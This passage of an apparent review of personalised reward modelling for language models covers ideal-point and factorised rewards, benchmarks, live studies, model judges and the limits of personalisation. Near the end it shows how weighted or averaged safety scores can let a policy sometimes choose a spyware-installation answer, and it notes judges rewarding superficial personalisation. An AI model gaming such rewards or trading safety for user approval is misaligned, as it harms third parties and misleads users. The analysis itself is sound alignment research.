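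| Response | Length | Reward if the ideal is 0 | Reward if the ideal is 2 | Reward if the ideal is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −4 | −16 |
| C | 2 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| A | 4 | −16 | −4 | 0 |

With the logistic function, the user whose ideal is 2 picks C over either rival 98% of the time.

This is closer to reward factorisation than it looks. Multiplying out the square gives

−(ℓ − a)² = −ℓ² + 2aℓ − a²

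The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison. The rest is a weighted sum of two shared functions, −ℓ² with a weight of 1 and ℓ with a weight of 2a. A factorised model would have to learn both functions from data, whereas the ideal-point model assumes them, which should help when data are scarce and the assumption is right. But the ideal-point model also fixes the weight on −ℓ² at 1 for everyone, so it can't distinguish a user who is fussy about length from one who has the same ideal but hardly minds missing it. It also can't represent someone who likes either one sentence or a full essay but nothing in between.

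In practice, the distances are between learned representations of whole responses, because distance in a language model's own embeddings may correspond poorly to what people find similar. Chen and colleagues build each user's ideal point from a few learned prototype points that all users share, using non-negative weights that sum to 1. A user is therefore still a set of weights, but the weights combine ideal points instead of reward functions. With prototypes at lengths 0 and 4, a user with equal weights has an ideal length of 2 and prefers C. In LoRe, a user with equal weights on a function that rewards short answers and one that rewards long answers would score A, B and C equally if both functions were linear in length.

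A second version of PAL lets the ideal depend on the prompt and measures similarity by angle instead of distance. The reward then becomes

Σ w_k · ⟨f(y), g_k(x)⟩

where f(y) represents the response, g_k(x) is the ideal that prototype k has for prompt x, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the same multiply-and-add operation as the dot. This is an ordinary weighted sum with LoRe's restriction on the weights.

PAL's most striking result comes from this second version. Chen and colleagues took a public dataset of people's choices between generated images and added colour filters to create two groups with different favourite colours. At the highest proportion of filtered pairs they tested, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model. The result shows that telling the groups apart helps, but it can't show that distance from an ideal works better than a weighted sum.

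The first version, which does use distance, predicted real choices between Reddit summaries hardly any better when it allowed raters to have different ideals. Its accuracy for known raters was 59.3% with one prototype, where everyone has the same ideal, and 59.7% with five. Chen and colleagues blame the data, because raters for such datasets get strict instructions that leave little room for taste. That may be part of the explanation, but Bose and colleagues gained several points using workers' choices on Reddit data, so some personal differences seem to remain despite the instructions. In simulations, PAL also did worse than a single reward when it had too few choices from each user.

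### Embeddings, examples and starting points

VPL and PAL both train a reward model, so the developer still has to train a policy to follow it. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces P-RLHF, which trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model. P-RLHF gives each user a few learned vectors, which enter the language model before the embeddings of the prompt's words. Training adjusts these user embeddings and the policy together on labelled preference pairs, using a version of the DPO loss in which the policy's probabilities depend on the user.

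In one version, the embedding for user i is

e_i = e₀ + o_i

where e₀ is common to everyone and o_i is that user's offset. The common part is meant to hold preferences that most people share, such as a liking for accurate answers. If users have written something about themselves, the system places that text in the input as well. The offset then only has to capture what they didn't say.

Li and colleagues report that P-RLHF produced responses closer to users' preferences than either ordinary training or prompting did, on two synthetic tasks and one with 1,500 real users. However, a new user who wasn't in the training data has no offset and gets e₀, so apart from the effect of any text they supply, they receive the same responses as every other new user. Learning an offset for them later would mean running training through the whole language model. An offset can also be large. Ten vectors of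 4,096 numbers each would come to 40,960 numbers per person, compared with six in PReF.

Group preference optimisation (GPO) keeps no summary of the user. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next choice directly from the embeddings of earlier ones. Its developers designed it for groups of people choosing among fixed answers to a question, but other researchers have since applied it to individuals. Because GPO doesn't compress the choices into a vector, it avoids the problem of that vector collapsing. However, it must process the earlier choices again for every prediction, and it produces no summary of the user that anyone could inspect.

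In meta reward modelling, Cai and colleagues return to treating a user as a weighted sum of base reward functions, but improve the point from which adaptation starts. During training, they split each user's choices into two parts. Starting from shared weights w₀, they use the first part to take one step towards the user's weights, then measure the loss on the second. They then update w₀ and the base functions to reduce that loss. This makes w₀ the starting point from which one step helps most, which need not be the average of everyone's weights.

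The vaccine example shows why the start matters. For the user who picked B over both A and C, one step of 0.1 from (0, 0) led to weights of (−0.21, 0.24), with a doubtful dislike of depth. Suppose instead that earlier users had taught the system to start at (0.5, 0.5). The two choices then pull in the direction

0.5 · (−3, 3) + 0.43 · (−1.2, 1.8) ≈ (−2.0, 2.3)

and the same step leads to about (0.30, 0.73). The user now appears to like depth a little and brevity a lot. Compare the predictions for response D, which scores 2 on both dimensions, against E, which scores 0 on both. From the first start, the user has a 52% chance of preferring D, and from the second an 89% chance. The second is far more plausible, and it comes from what other people wanted, not from anything this user did.

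Cai and colleagues also give more weight during training to users whose choices the model predicts badly even after adapting to them. The aim is similar to that of training for the worst-off group. A high loss can reflect an unusual taste, but it can also reflect random clicking, and giving random clicks more weight teaches the model nothing. Removing the extra weight lowered accuracy on PRISM only slightly, from 64.9% to 64.5% for unseen users and from 37.9% to 37.2% for the worst-predicted tenth of them. Removing the learned starting point lowered overall accuracy more, to 63.1%.

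### Describing the user in words

A language model can also read a person's past choices between responses and write a short profile of what they seem to want, such as "prefers direct answers and skips background detail". The profile goes into the prompt of a model that judges responses, or of the model that writes them.

In SynthesizeMe (2025), a language model reasons about a user's earlier choices, writes a persona and builds a prompt from it to guide a language-model judge. In PLUS, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) also train the model that writes the user summaries, using reinforcement learning to reward summaries that help a reward model predict the user's choices. In P-GenRM (2026), the reward model writes a persona and a scoring rubric for the user before it gives a score. AlignX (2025) provides more than a million training examples for this kind of work, linking information about a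 person to their preferences.

A written profile can express conditions that a short list of weights can't, such as "one line for conversions, but a full explanation for anything medical". A language model can also interpret the profile using what it already knows about people. If a user mentions revising for a nursing exam, the model can guess that they would welcome definitions and practice questions, even though they have never chosen between such responses. A weighted sum could learn that only from other nursing students' choices. A developer can also keep the profile after replacing the language model, whereas a hidden vector works only with the network it was trained with.

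The main attraction for users is that they can read the profile and change it. Someone who sees "prefers direct answers" can add "except when I'm studying", which is quicker than conveying the exception through more comparisons. They probably couldn't correct an entry of the vector z in the same way.

The knowledge that makes written profiles powerful also lets a language model infer things about users that their choices don't support. Suppose a user prefers the plainer of two explanations of pensions. A language model might describe them as an older person with little financial knowledge, and the system might then simplify every answer, including answers about software that they write for a living. The choice was evidence that they preferred one plain explanation, not evidence of their age. Wu and Bodhwani's warning about demographic labels applies more strongly here because the model invented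 the label. A set of weights can be just as wrong about what a user wants, but it can't contain an invented claim about their age.

Testing a profile against choices that the model hasn't seen is a partial safeguard. A developer could remove each sentence in turn and keep it only if the predictions get worse without it. But an invented trait can pass this test. If people who like plain explanations of pensions also like plain explanations of tax, then "older person with little financial knowledge" will predict the next choice well, and the user may still object to it. A stricter rule would allow statements about responses ("prefers plain explanations of finance") and forbid statements about the user that the user hadn't made. This rule would lose some of the benefit of the model's background knowledge.

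Editing also works only if the system uses the text. A counterpart to the swap test for VPL is to change "prefers short answers" to "prefers long answers" and check whether the ranking of responses reverses. If it doesn't, the system isn't using the profile, and a user who corrects it will reasonably but wrongly believe that the system has changed.

### Comparisons by the methods' own developers

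Nearly every paper in this area reports that its own method is best. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and PAL on their Attributes dataset, which uses a language model to simulate users. They gave all three methods the same number of tuning attempts and averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
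| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

It is unclear what these percentages measure, because the text calls them AUC-ROC (the probability that a reward model correctly separates the two kinds of choice) while the table's caption calls them win rates against the original model's responses. In both cases 50% would mean no benefit, so the ranking is meaningful even if the size of the differences isn't.

After five answers, the difference between VPL and PReF is within the margin of error of nearly 2 points. With more answers, PReF keeps improving and VPL does not. Shenfeld and colleagues take this as a sign that an encoder has trouble using many examples, whereas logistic regression adds each new answer as another term in the sum. PAL may have done poorly partly because of the dataset. The users' traits come in opposite pairs, such as wordy and concise, so probably nobody wants a medium-length answer, which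 is the case that ideal points handle best.

Cai and colleagues made a broader comparison using real people's choices. The table gives the accuracy for unseen users, averaged over 20 random splits of the users. Reddit workers each supplied 50 choices for adaptation. PRISM participants had about six conversations each, half of which were used for adaptation.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 choices per seen worker |
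|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, prompted | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Meta reward modelling, older embeddings | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta reward modelling, newer embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% |

Most personalised methods do no better than the single reward on PRISM, and the few gains on either dataset are small. Results typically varied by about a point depending on how the users were divided, so most differences are too small to rank the methods. The headline result for meta reward modelling uses embeddings from a newer reward model than the other methods seem to have used. With the older embeddings, meta reward modelling leads the single reward by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit.

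LoRe's result is the most surprising. Bose and colleagues reported 71% for LoRe on unseen PRISM users and 61% for a pooled model. Cai and colleagues, who say they chose the same datasets, found LoRe slightly behind the pooled model. The pooled model's score differs by 3 points between the two papers, while LoRe's differs by 8, so different data alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Perhaps one team tuned LoRe better, or one had a lucky split of users. A 10-point gain from a handful of real choices looks doubtful until an independent team repeats the test.

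SynthesizeMe's figures are less certain than the rest because Cai and colleagues tested it on only a quarter of each user's choices, as writing personas and judgements was slow. Its fine-tuned version is about as accurate as the single reward. If a readable profile doesn't reduce accuracy, a developer might still prefer it because it gives users control.

The simplest alternative to all these methods is to let people write their own instructions. PRISM's participants did this, so Shenfeld and colleagues could compare the participants' system prompts with PReF. Responses generated with a participant's own prompt beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's responses won 76.7% of the time after five answers from the user and 80.2% after ten.

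But a language model playing each participant judged these responses, not the participants themselves, and it had also made most of the choices that PReF learned from. PReF could therefore learn patterns in the simulator's choices, while the prompts came from people whom the simulator may have imitated badly. PReF also picks words that score highly on its reward functions, which can improve a response for any reader. Shenfeld and colleagues found that PReF's win rate on PRISM was around 10% higher than that of a single reward model used in the same way. The single reward model's win rate would then be roughly 70%, also well ahead of the prompts, even though it used no information about the participant.

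## How well do these methods work with real people?

Most experiments so far have used synthetic users, whose choices came from a formula, a reward model or a prompted language model. Others tested whether a method could predict choices that real people had already made between responses that had not been personalised. Very few asked people to judge responses that a system had personalised for them. A personalised product has to satisfy its user, so results with synthetic users and recorded choices matter mainly if they predict that user's judgement.

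### Whose choices are in the data?

PRISM contains data from real individuals, who judged responses and described themselves, including their age, religion, values and reasons for using chatbots. They also rated how much they cared about qualities such as creativity and factuality, on a scale up to 100. One participant gave factuality 100 and creativity 72, and asked the model to behave like a loyal friend who doesn't make bad news sound good.

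PERSONA (2024) replaces the participants with a language model, which reads a profile and picks the response such a person would prefer. Shenfeld and colleagues used this procedure for the synthetic choices they added to PRISM. They kept 2,262 prompts they considered controversial and had a language model rewrite one response in each pair to suit a randomly chosen participant. GPT-4o then chose between the two responses on the participants' behalf.

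PersonalLLM uses reward models and mixtures of them as its users, so it includes no real people or descriptions of people. PersonalRewardBench, released with SynthesizeMe in 2025, uses choices made by real people. It takes questions suited to personalisation from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' responses.

| Dataset | Who the user is | Who makes the choices |
|---|---|---|
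| PRISM | A real participant | The participant |
| Reddit summaries | A real paid worker | The worker |
| PersonalRewardBench | A real user of Chatbot Arena or PRISM | The user |
| PERSONA | A written profile | A language model playing the profile |
| PersonalLLM | A reward model or a mixture of several | The reward scores |

### How much is there to gain?

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three datasets in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. Before training anything, they measured how much the users in each dataset disagreed. One dataset, P-Soups, is the synthetic data from *Personalized Soups*, in which users have opposite preferences about style. Another contains Reddit summaries, for which they used the five workers who had judged the most pairs.

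| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% differ from the majority | How often each user agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups (synthetic) | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM (synthetic) | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit (real) | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

Personalised methods gained more on datasets where users disagreed more, and they gained most on P-Soups, a synthetic dataset built from opposite preferences. On Reddit, all but one performed about as well as a single pooled reward model. The exception, which puts a user's earlier choices in the prompt, did worse. Results on a synthetic dataset like P-Soups are therefore weak evidence of how much real users would gain.

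Average accuracy can hide poor results for individual users. On PersonalLLM, one user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted this user's preferences poorly, while separate reward models for each user did well for every user. The reward-model version of P-RLHF, which combines shared training with a learned vector for each user, had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets but only partly corrected the problem for this user.

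Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and people's consistency with themselves. They estimate that consistency at no more than about 0.9. If a pooled model could match the Reddit majority, personalisation could then add only 3 to 9 points. But the majority includes each worker's own vote, which inflates agreement. If all five workers judged a pair by flipping a coin, each would agree with the majority 69% of the time. The possible gain on Reddit may therefore be larger than the table suggests, although the methods Dong and colleagues tested did not achieve it.

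### How consistent are people with themselves?

The figure of 0.9 is an estimate, because none of the three datasets records the same person judging the same pair twice. Dong and colleagues base it on survey research, where a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 to 0.9 counts as desirable. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely people's answers to different questions in a survey correlate, so it doesn't directly give the chance that someone repeats a choice. Dong and colleagues also cite research in which people were less consistent when they didn't care about the subject or when the options were nearly the same. Both conditions are common when people compare chatbot responses.

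People's inconsistency limits how accurately any method can predict their choices. If someone picks the response they really prefer with probability q each time, they give the same answer twice with probability q² + (1 − q)², and no method can predict their choices with accuracy above q.

| Chance of repeating a choice | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 89% |
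| 90% | 95% |

The limit is lower still if people are sure about some pairs and guess on others. In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, the best method predicted 65.2% of choices by new PRISM users. That could be close to the limit or quite far from it, depending on how often these participants would make the same choice if shown the same pair again, which nobody seems to have measured.

Developers can make synthetic users as consistent as they like. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, asked GPT-4o to choose between responses on behalf of short written personas. At first its choices were close to random, with an average entropy of 0.64 nats, equivalent to choosing the same response 66% of the time. They then had a language model add details to each persona wherever it gave no basis for a choice, which cut the entropy to 0.13 nats, equivalent to 97%. They also dropped pairs of responses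 if the choice changed when their order was reversed, and regenerated data when the personas disagreed too much. These steps make the training data easier to learn from, but they probably also make the synthetic users more predictable than real people.

### Two live studies

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF, their version of reward factorisation, on 28 volunteers, though a chart in their appendix shows results for 25. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each saw 30 prompts with two responses and picked the better one, or neither. They did not know that PReF used their first 15 choices to estimate their weights and that only the last 15 counted as the test.

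Each test pair set GPT-4o's ordinary response against a personalised one. To produce the personalised response, GPT-4o rewrote the ordinary one many times with randomly chosen traits, such as formal or humorous, and PReF picked the version that best fitted the volunteer's weights. The personalised response won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The paper's abstract mentions adapting to a user from 10 of the user's answers shortly before it reports this result, but the volunteers had given 15.

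The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would produce, which suggests that the volunteers differed a lot. The chart also shows that some preferred the personalised response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their base reward functions covered too few attributes to help everyone. It is encouraging that the functions worked for real people at all, since they came entirely from synthetic users.

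FSPO puts a user's earlier choices in the prompt and trains the language model to favour the responses that this user would choose, using a loss related to DPO's. Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B this way on 1,500 synthetic personas. They recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, with equal numbers from each gender and continent. Each participant chose between pairs of responses and then judged personalised responses to new questions, 11 in all.

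Participants preferred FSPO's responses to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate varied responses from the same dataset 72.3% of the time. The reported margin of 1.93 points on the first figure looks like one standard error, since 550 choices would give a standard error of about 2 points. A 95% interval would then be roughly 64% to 72%, or wider if participants differed as much as PReF's volunteers did. The questions were requests for harmless recommendations, on subjects like travel, so the study doesn't show how people would react to personalised answers about politics or religion.

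In both studies, people preferred the personalised responses, but personalisation may not be the reason. PReF compared a personalised response, which was the best of many revisions, with a first draft by an older model that had no information about the user. A pooled reward model choosing from the same revisions might also have beaten the first draft. FSPO's results with synthetic personas show how large an improvement without personalisation could be.

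| System | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|
| User's choices in the prompt, no extra training | 63.2% |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | 67.3% |
| Preference training with the IPO loss | 72.4% |
| FSPO with the same loss | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true description | 90.9% |

The third row appears to show the result of ordinary training on everyone's choices, with no information about the user. If so, ordinary training accounts for 22.4 of FSPO's 32.6 points above an even split. The live study didn't test FSPO against a model trained this way, and such a model might have done nearly as well with real people.

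Researchers could separate the two effects with a simple control, showing each participant one response personalised for them and another that the same system personalised for somebody else. Both responses would benefit equally from revision and general training, so a preference for the first would have to come from the system's use of information about that participant.

### Personalized RewardBench

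Live studies are slow and expensive, so researchers also want a fixed test that predicts their results. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds one from LaMP-QA, a dataset of users' questions and their earlier posts. Each question has a list of criteria for what that user needs from an answer. For someone with a problem at work, one criterion might be advice on talking to their supervisor.

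Gemini 3 Flash wrote two responses to each of 2,830 questions. It was given the user's criteria for the "chosen" response and told to avoid meeting them for the "rejected" one. A reward model passes if it scores the chosen response higher, although the user who asked the question never chose between the two.

Five annotators divided the responses between them and scored them from 1 to 5, and the team regenerated those with problems. The table gives the range of average scores across the three subjects (arts, lifestyle and society).

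| Quality | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Meets the user's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The chosen and rejected responses differ by far the most on the user's criteria, as intended. But in Ma and colleagues' own scores, the rejected responses are also somewhat worse in general, which contradicts their claim that the responses differ only on those criteria. A reward model can therefore do better than chance without knowing anything about the user.

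Ma and colleagues tested most of the models without the user's history. The best result was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions. When Gemini was given the criteria for what the user needed, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the pairs are clear with that information. The 75.94% therefore measures how well a model can do with general good sense alone, and isn't a limit on how well a system could personalise.

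Style may also contribute. A simple classifier given only the frequency of common words like "the" and "of" in each response could distinguish chosen from rejected responses 61% to 65% of the time. However, paraphrasing all the responses changed the average accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, so those models don't seem to depend on exact wording.

Ma and colleagues also trained five reward models on choices from Chatbot Arena, with and without a profile of the user. These are averages over the three subjects:

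| Method | 3B model, no profile | 3B model, profile | 8B model, no profile | 8B model, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |

The best result comes from plain Bradley-Terry training on the smaller model with no profile. VPL does better than Bradley-Terry on the larger model but much worse on the smaller one, so the table doesn't support a general ranking. The "no profile" label also isn't entirely accurate, since the Bradley-Terry model still received some context about the user, according to an appendix.

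More importantly, VPL and PAL infer a user's preferences from several earlier choices, but each user in this test has only one question, so there are none. Ma and colleagues had to replace PAL's learned weights for each user with a network that estimates those weights from the user's posts. Low scores show that these adapted versions are poor at reading profiles, but the test doesn't measure how well the original methods learn from choices.

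The last part of the study tested whether a good score on the test predicts better responses. Six reward models each guided a small language model, once by best-of-16 and once by reinforcement learning, and a larger language model judged the results by the users' criteria. The rank correlation between test accuracy and these judgements was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For the two parts of PersonalRewardBench, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

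Ma and colleagues' claim that their test is a faithful predictor is much too strong. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The least accurate of the six, at 54%, produced the second-best responses under both methods. The reinforcement learning also looks unstable, perhaps because it had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training with one reward model raised the small model's score on lifestyle questions from 0.15 to 0.36 but lowered its score on society questions from 0.14 to 0.02.

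### Can a language model judge for the user?

Researchers would hardly need live studies if a language model could reliably predict which response a user would prefer. Published rates of agreement between model judges and people range from excellent to poor, and much of the difference seems to depend on what the model has to judge.

Judges usually agree with people when somebody has already written down what counts as a good response. In Personalized RewardBench, the judge saw each user's criteria and agreed with the annotators about which response met them better in 97.5% of pairs. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with the majority of nine computer science students in 90% of 419 comparisons. The students saw the same user profile as the judge and picked the response that was more personalised and useful. In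 *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), six annotators followed the same guidelines as the judge for spotting faults such as irrelevant personalisation and flattery, and their agreement with the judge ranged from 71% to 97%.

But agreement between the judge and these annotators about whether a response fits a description of the user is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the annotators was the user. If the description is wrong, the judge and the annotators will make the same mistake.

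Language-model judges can miss what a response leaves out, even when they are given a full history. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), some responses failed to use relevant information about the user. On 36 such cases, each of two human annotators recognised 94.4% of the errors, while the best language-model judge with published results recognised 63.9%. Across the wider set of these errors, the judges called 26.6% of the responses too personalised, when in fact they were not personalised enough. Training a model to score well with such a judge could therefore reduce personalisation where users wanted more.

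In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) ran a larger test using 550 conversations by 50 real users, taken from existing public data. They extracted facts about each user. Five language models then wrote responses to new prompts, with and without the facts that annotators had marked as relevant. Three annotators compared the two versions on a five-point scale, giving 1,101 judgements.

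Raters judged the personalised response no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. This includes ties, so personalisation didn't necessarily make most responses worse. Responses by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged slightly above the neutral score, while some open models did worse when they personalised. The prompts came from a different dataset, so the users had never asked these questions. The raters were also strangers, who may not notice details that a user would value. Still, the study shows that knowing relevant facts about someone doesn't automatically lead to a better response.

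Every language-model judge rated the personalised responses more highly than the annotators did. The best judge's ratings correlated at about 0.37 with the annotators' ratings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such judges are unreliable, but the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325. If the 0.37 is a correlation with the average of the three annotators' ratings, a fourth person who agreed with them as much as they agreed with each other would correlate with that average at about 0.44. The best judge is therefore not much worse than another stranger, though neither is a good substitute for the user.

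Some models used as judges also reward the appearance of personalisation. Several open models gave higher scores to responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, such as "Given your interest in machine learning", whereas the annotators hardly cared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored such responses 0.39 points lower. The models that wrote these phrases most often also tended to reward them most as judges, although this pattern is tentative with only five models. A model that grades its own style of personalisation will probably overrate it.

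### Does a current model need a personal reward model?

A developer could skip reward factorisation and put the user's history in the prompt of a capable model. Early tests were discouraging. When Dong and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a user's three most relevant earlier choices, it predicted new choices little better than chance. In FSPO's tests, the untrained 3B model with choices in its prompt won 63.2% of the time, nearly 20 points less than the trained version. But these are small, old models, and much of their difficulty may be in working out what the listed choices have in common.

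The case for special training is weaker once a model has an accurate statement of what the user wants. The same untrained 3B model won 90.9% of the time when given the true description of each persona, slightly more than the best version of FSPO. The judge also read the description, so the test favours systems that follow it closely. Even so, this result and Gemini's near-perfect scores with the users' criteria suggest that the hard part is finding out what someone wants.

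Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B list facts about users from their conversations. The share of facts that annotators found faulty was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. The most common error was generalising from too little evidence, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had asked for one translation. In another case, the model mistook a job history in a fictional cover letter for the user's own. A small classifier trained on the annotators' labels caught many of these errors. When it sent doubtful facts back for revision, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90% on a sample of 250.

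Models also treat too many facts about a user as relevant. Annotators thought that about 20% of the facts were relevant to a given prompt, while the five language models marked 40% to 60%. The annotators considered only a third of the facts that GPT-5.4 marked to be relevant. Training Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, on human judgements raised its equivalent figure from 27% to 61%. Before this training, it had generated an argument that a user's creativity should affect the answer to a simple factual question.

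Ma and colleagues found something similar with reward models. Pasting a user's earlier posts into the input made the ready-made models less accurate. They got better results by training a separate model to turn the posts into a short list of likely criteria, which they gave to the reward model. This usually restored the lost accuracy and often gave better results than using no profile. So a history may need processing before it helps, but the processing can produce plain text instead of a personal reward.

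PReF did beat the prompts that PRISM's participants had written, but only with a language model as the judge. Its live study didn't test GPT-4o with the volunteer's 15 choices in the prompt, which would have been the natural comparison because it uses the same information and needs no base functions. Personal rewards may still be useful when people's choices show tastes they can't describe, or when including a long history in every prompt costs too much.

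For most developers with access to a strong current model, a short profile that the user can edit seems the better place to start. They could then ask the same users to compare the responses the model writes using the profile with those that a personal reward model picks from the same model's drafts. The comparison should also include responses that a pooled reward model picks from those drafts, and users should see some pairs again a few weeks later to measure how often they repeat their choices.

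## What should stay the same for every user?

Somebody has to decide how far a model should go along with what users want, because more accurate predictions of their choices don't settle that question. A system that could predict exactly which response each user would choose could write an explanation of vaccines at the length each of them prefers. It could also predict which users would rather be told that vaccines are a hoax, and which would like a threat to send to a neighbour.

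### The case for adapting widely

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, set out the arguments for and against personalisation before the main chatbots offered much of it. Their case in favour starts with the people who supply the training data. Five contractors provided half the judgements in one OpenAI dataset, and about 20 workers provided 80% of an Anthropic dataset. They argue that a model trained on such data is already personalised, but to a few unrepresentative workers following a company's instructions. When asked what a wedding looks like, one OpenAI system gave an answer that favoured Western customs. A model personalised to its user could start from that user's customs instead.

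They also expect that people who write in a dialect, or whose disabilities affect how they communicate, will need less effort to adapt to the model. Some newer evidence suggests that people like personalised models. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Kirk and others in which users preferred responses from models fine-tuned on user preference data over unpersonalised responses and over responses personalised through the prompt.

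Many of the risks come from the same features as the benefits. People can more easily depend on a more useful model and are more likely to confide in a more sympathetic one. Kirk and colleagues point out that some harms would come from a system that works badly and others from one that works too well. Better preference learning should reduce mistaken assumptions about a user, but it could make dependence worse.

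Personalisation can also narrow what a user sees. If someone picks the short explanation of vaccines twice and then receives only short answers, they have no chance to show that they sometimes want a long one. On political questions, the same loop could keep showing people opinions they already hold. Both Kirk and colleagues and Guan and colleagues warn that this could divide society into echo chambers. Much of their evidence comes from social media and search engines, so for chatbots the warning is more a prediction than a finding. Echo chambers also aren't inevitable, since a user may want answers that fit their culture and still want to hear opposing views.

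### Taste, fact and other people

The argument for following the user is strongest on matters of taste, such as length, formality and humour. A user who chooses a sarcastic assistant is also the one who reads its replies, so their choices are nearly all the evidence a developer needs.

Matters of fact are different, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on the user's weights w_u. Suppose a user always picks responses that agree with a false claim about vaccines. If one of the base reward functions captures agreement with that claim, adaptation will give that function a positive weight. Twenty more choices would estimate the weight more precisely, and the system would then repeat the falsehood more reliably.

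The user can still affect how the model presents a fact, for example by preferring a gentle correction to a blunt one. A correct answer can also depend on the user's circumstances. The right advice about a tenancy depends on where the tenant lives, and the right advice about a painkiller depends on what else the patient takes. In the notation used earlier, those circumstances belong in the prompt x rather than in the preference weights, which describe what the user would like to hear.

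Other requests affect people who aren't in the conversation. If a user asks for help tracking a former partner, a perfect model of that user's reward captures how much they want the help, but not the former partner's interests. Averaging the rewards of all users wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the former partner may not use the product. A law or a company rule has to protect the former partner's interests instead.

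Politics and religion don't fit neatly into these categories. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a personalised model might express different political views, but only within the limits of liberal democratic values. A company could also require it to present several viewpoints on contentious topics, such as whether cannabis should be legal. One objection is that the company would then be deciding which opinions are acceptable. Kirk and colleagues make much the same complaint about training for a single audience, and they accept that any choice of limits is a contentious value judgement.

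Having no limits is also a choice, and some of the resulting harm falls on other people. But the objection is a good reason to keep the fixed rules few and to tie them to identifiable harms. Factual questions need similar care, because companies can be wrong about facts too. A sensible rule would apply the same standard of evidence for everyone, so that answers depend on the evidence rather than on who is asking.

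### Why a weight can't serve as a limit

A developer might hope to enforce these limits by adding safety as a reward dimension with a large weight. Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages, and the model can write either of two responses.

| Response | Usefulness to the user | Safety | Reward at weights (0.4, 0.6) | Reward at weights (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests how to raise the suspicion with the partner | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
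| Explains how to install spyware | 10 | −4 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

The spyware response wins whenever usefulness has more than half of the weight. In a personalised system, the user can give it that much weight by moving a slider or by choosing compliant answers often enough. Fixing the weight on safety at 0.9 would only mean that a breach needs a higher usefulness score to win. A response with a safety score of −4 would need a usefulness score above 58. If usefulness can't go above 10, that response can't win, but milder breaches still can. For example, a response that scores 10 for usefulness and −0.5 for safety would beat one that scores 4 for usefulness and 0 for safety.

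With a constraint, the developer instead picks the most useful response among those whose safety score is at least some minimum, here 0. This rules out the spyware response, whatever the weights are and however useful it is.

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, brought this idea into the training of language models. It uses people's choices to train two separate models, one that scores helpfulness and one that scores harm. Then it maximises average helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. With a safety score in place of the harm score, the problem becomes

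max over policies of min over λ ≥ 0 of E[usefulness] + λ · (E[safety] − b)

where b is the floor. The multiplier λ rises while average safety is below the floor and falls when there is safety to spare. The formula resembles a weighted sum, but the training process sets λ, so a user who cares little about safety can't turn it down.

Because the constraint applies to average safety, it can still allow harmful responses. At λ = 1 and b = 0, both responses in the table score 6, so the policy can mix them without lowering its score. If it writes the safe response two thirds of the time and gives instructions for installing spyware the other third, average safety is exactly 0 and average usefulness is 6. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the starting model, this is the best policy that the constraint allows.

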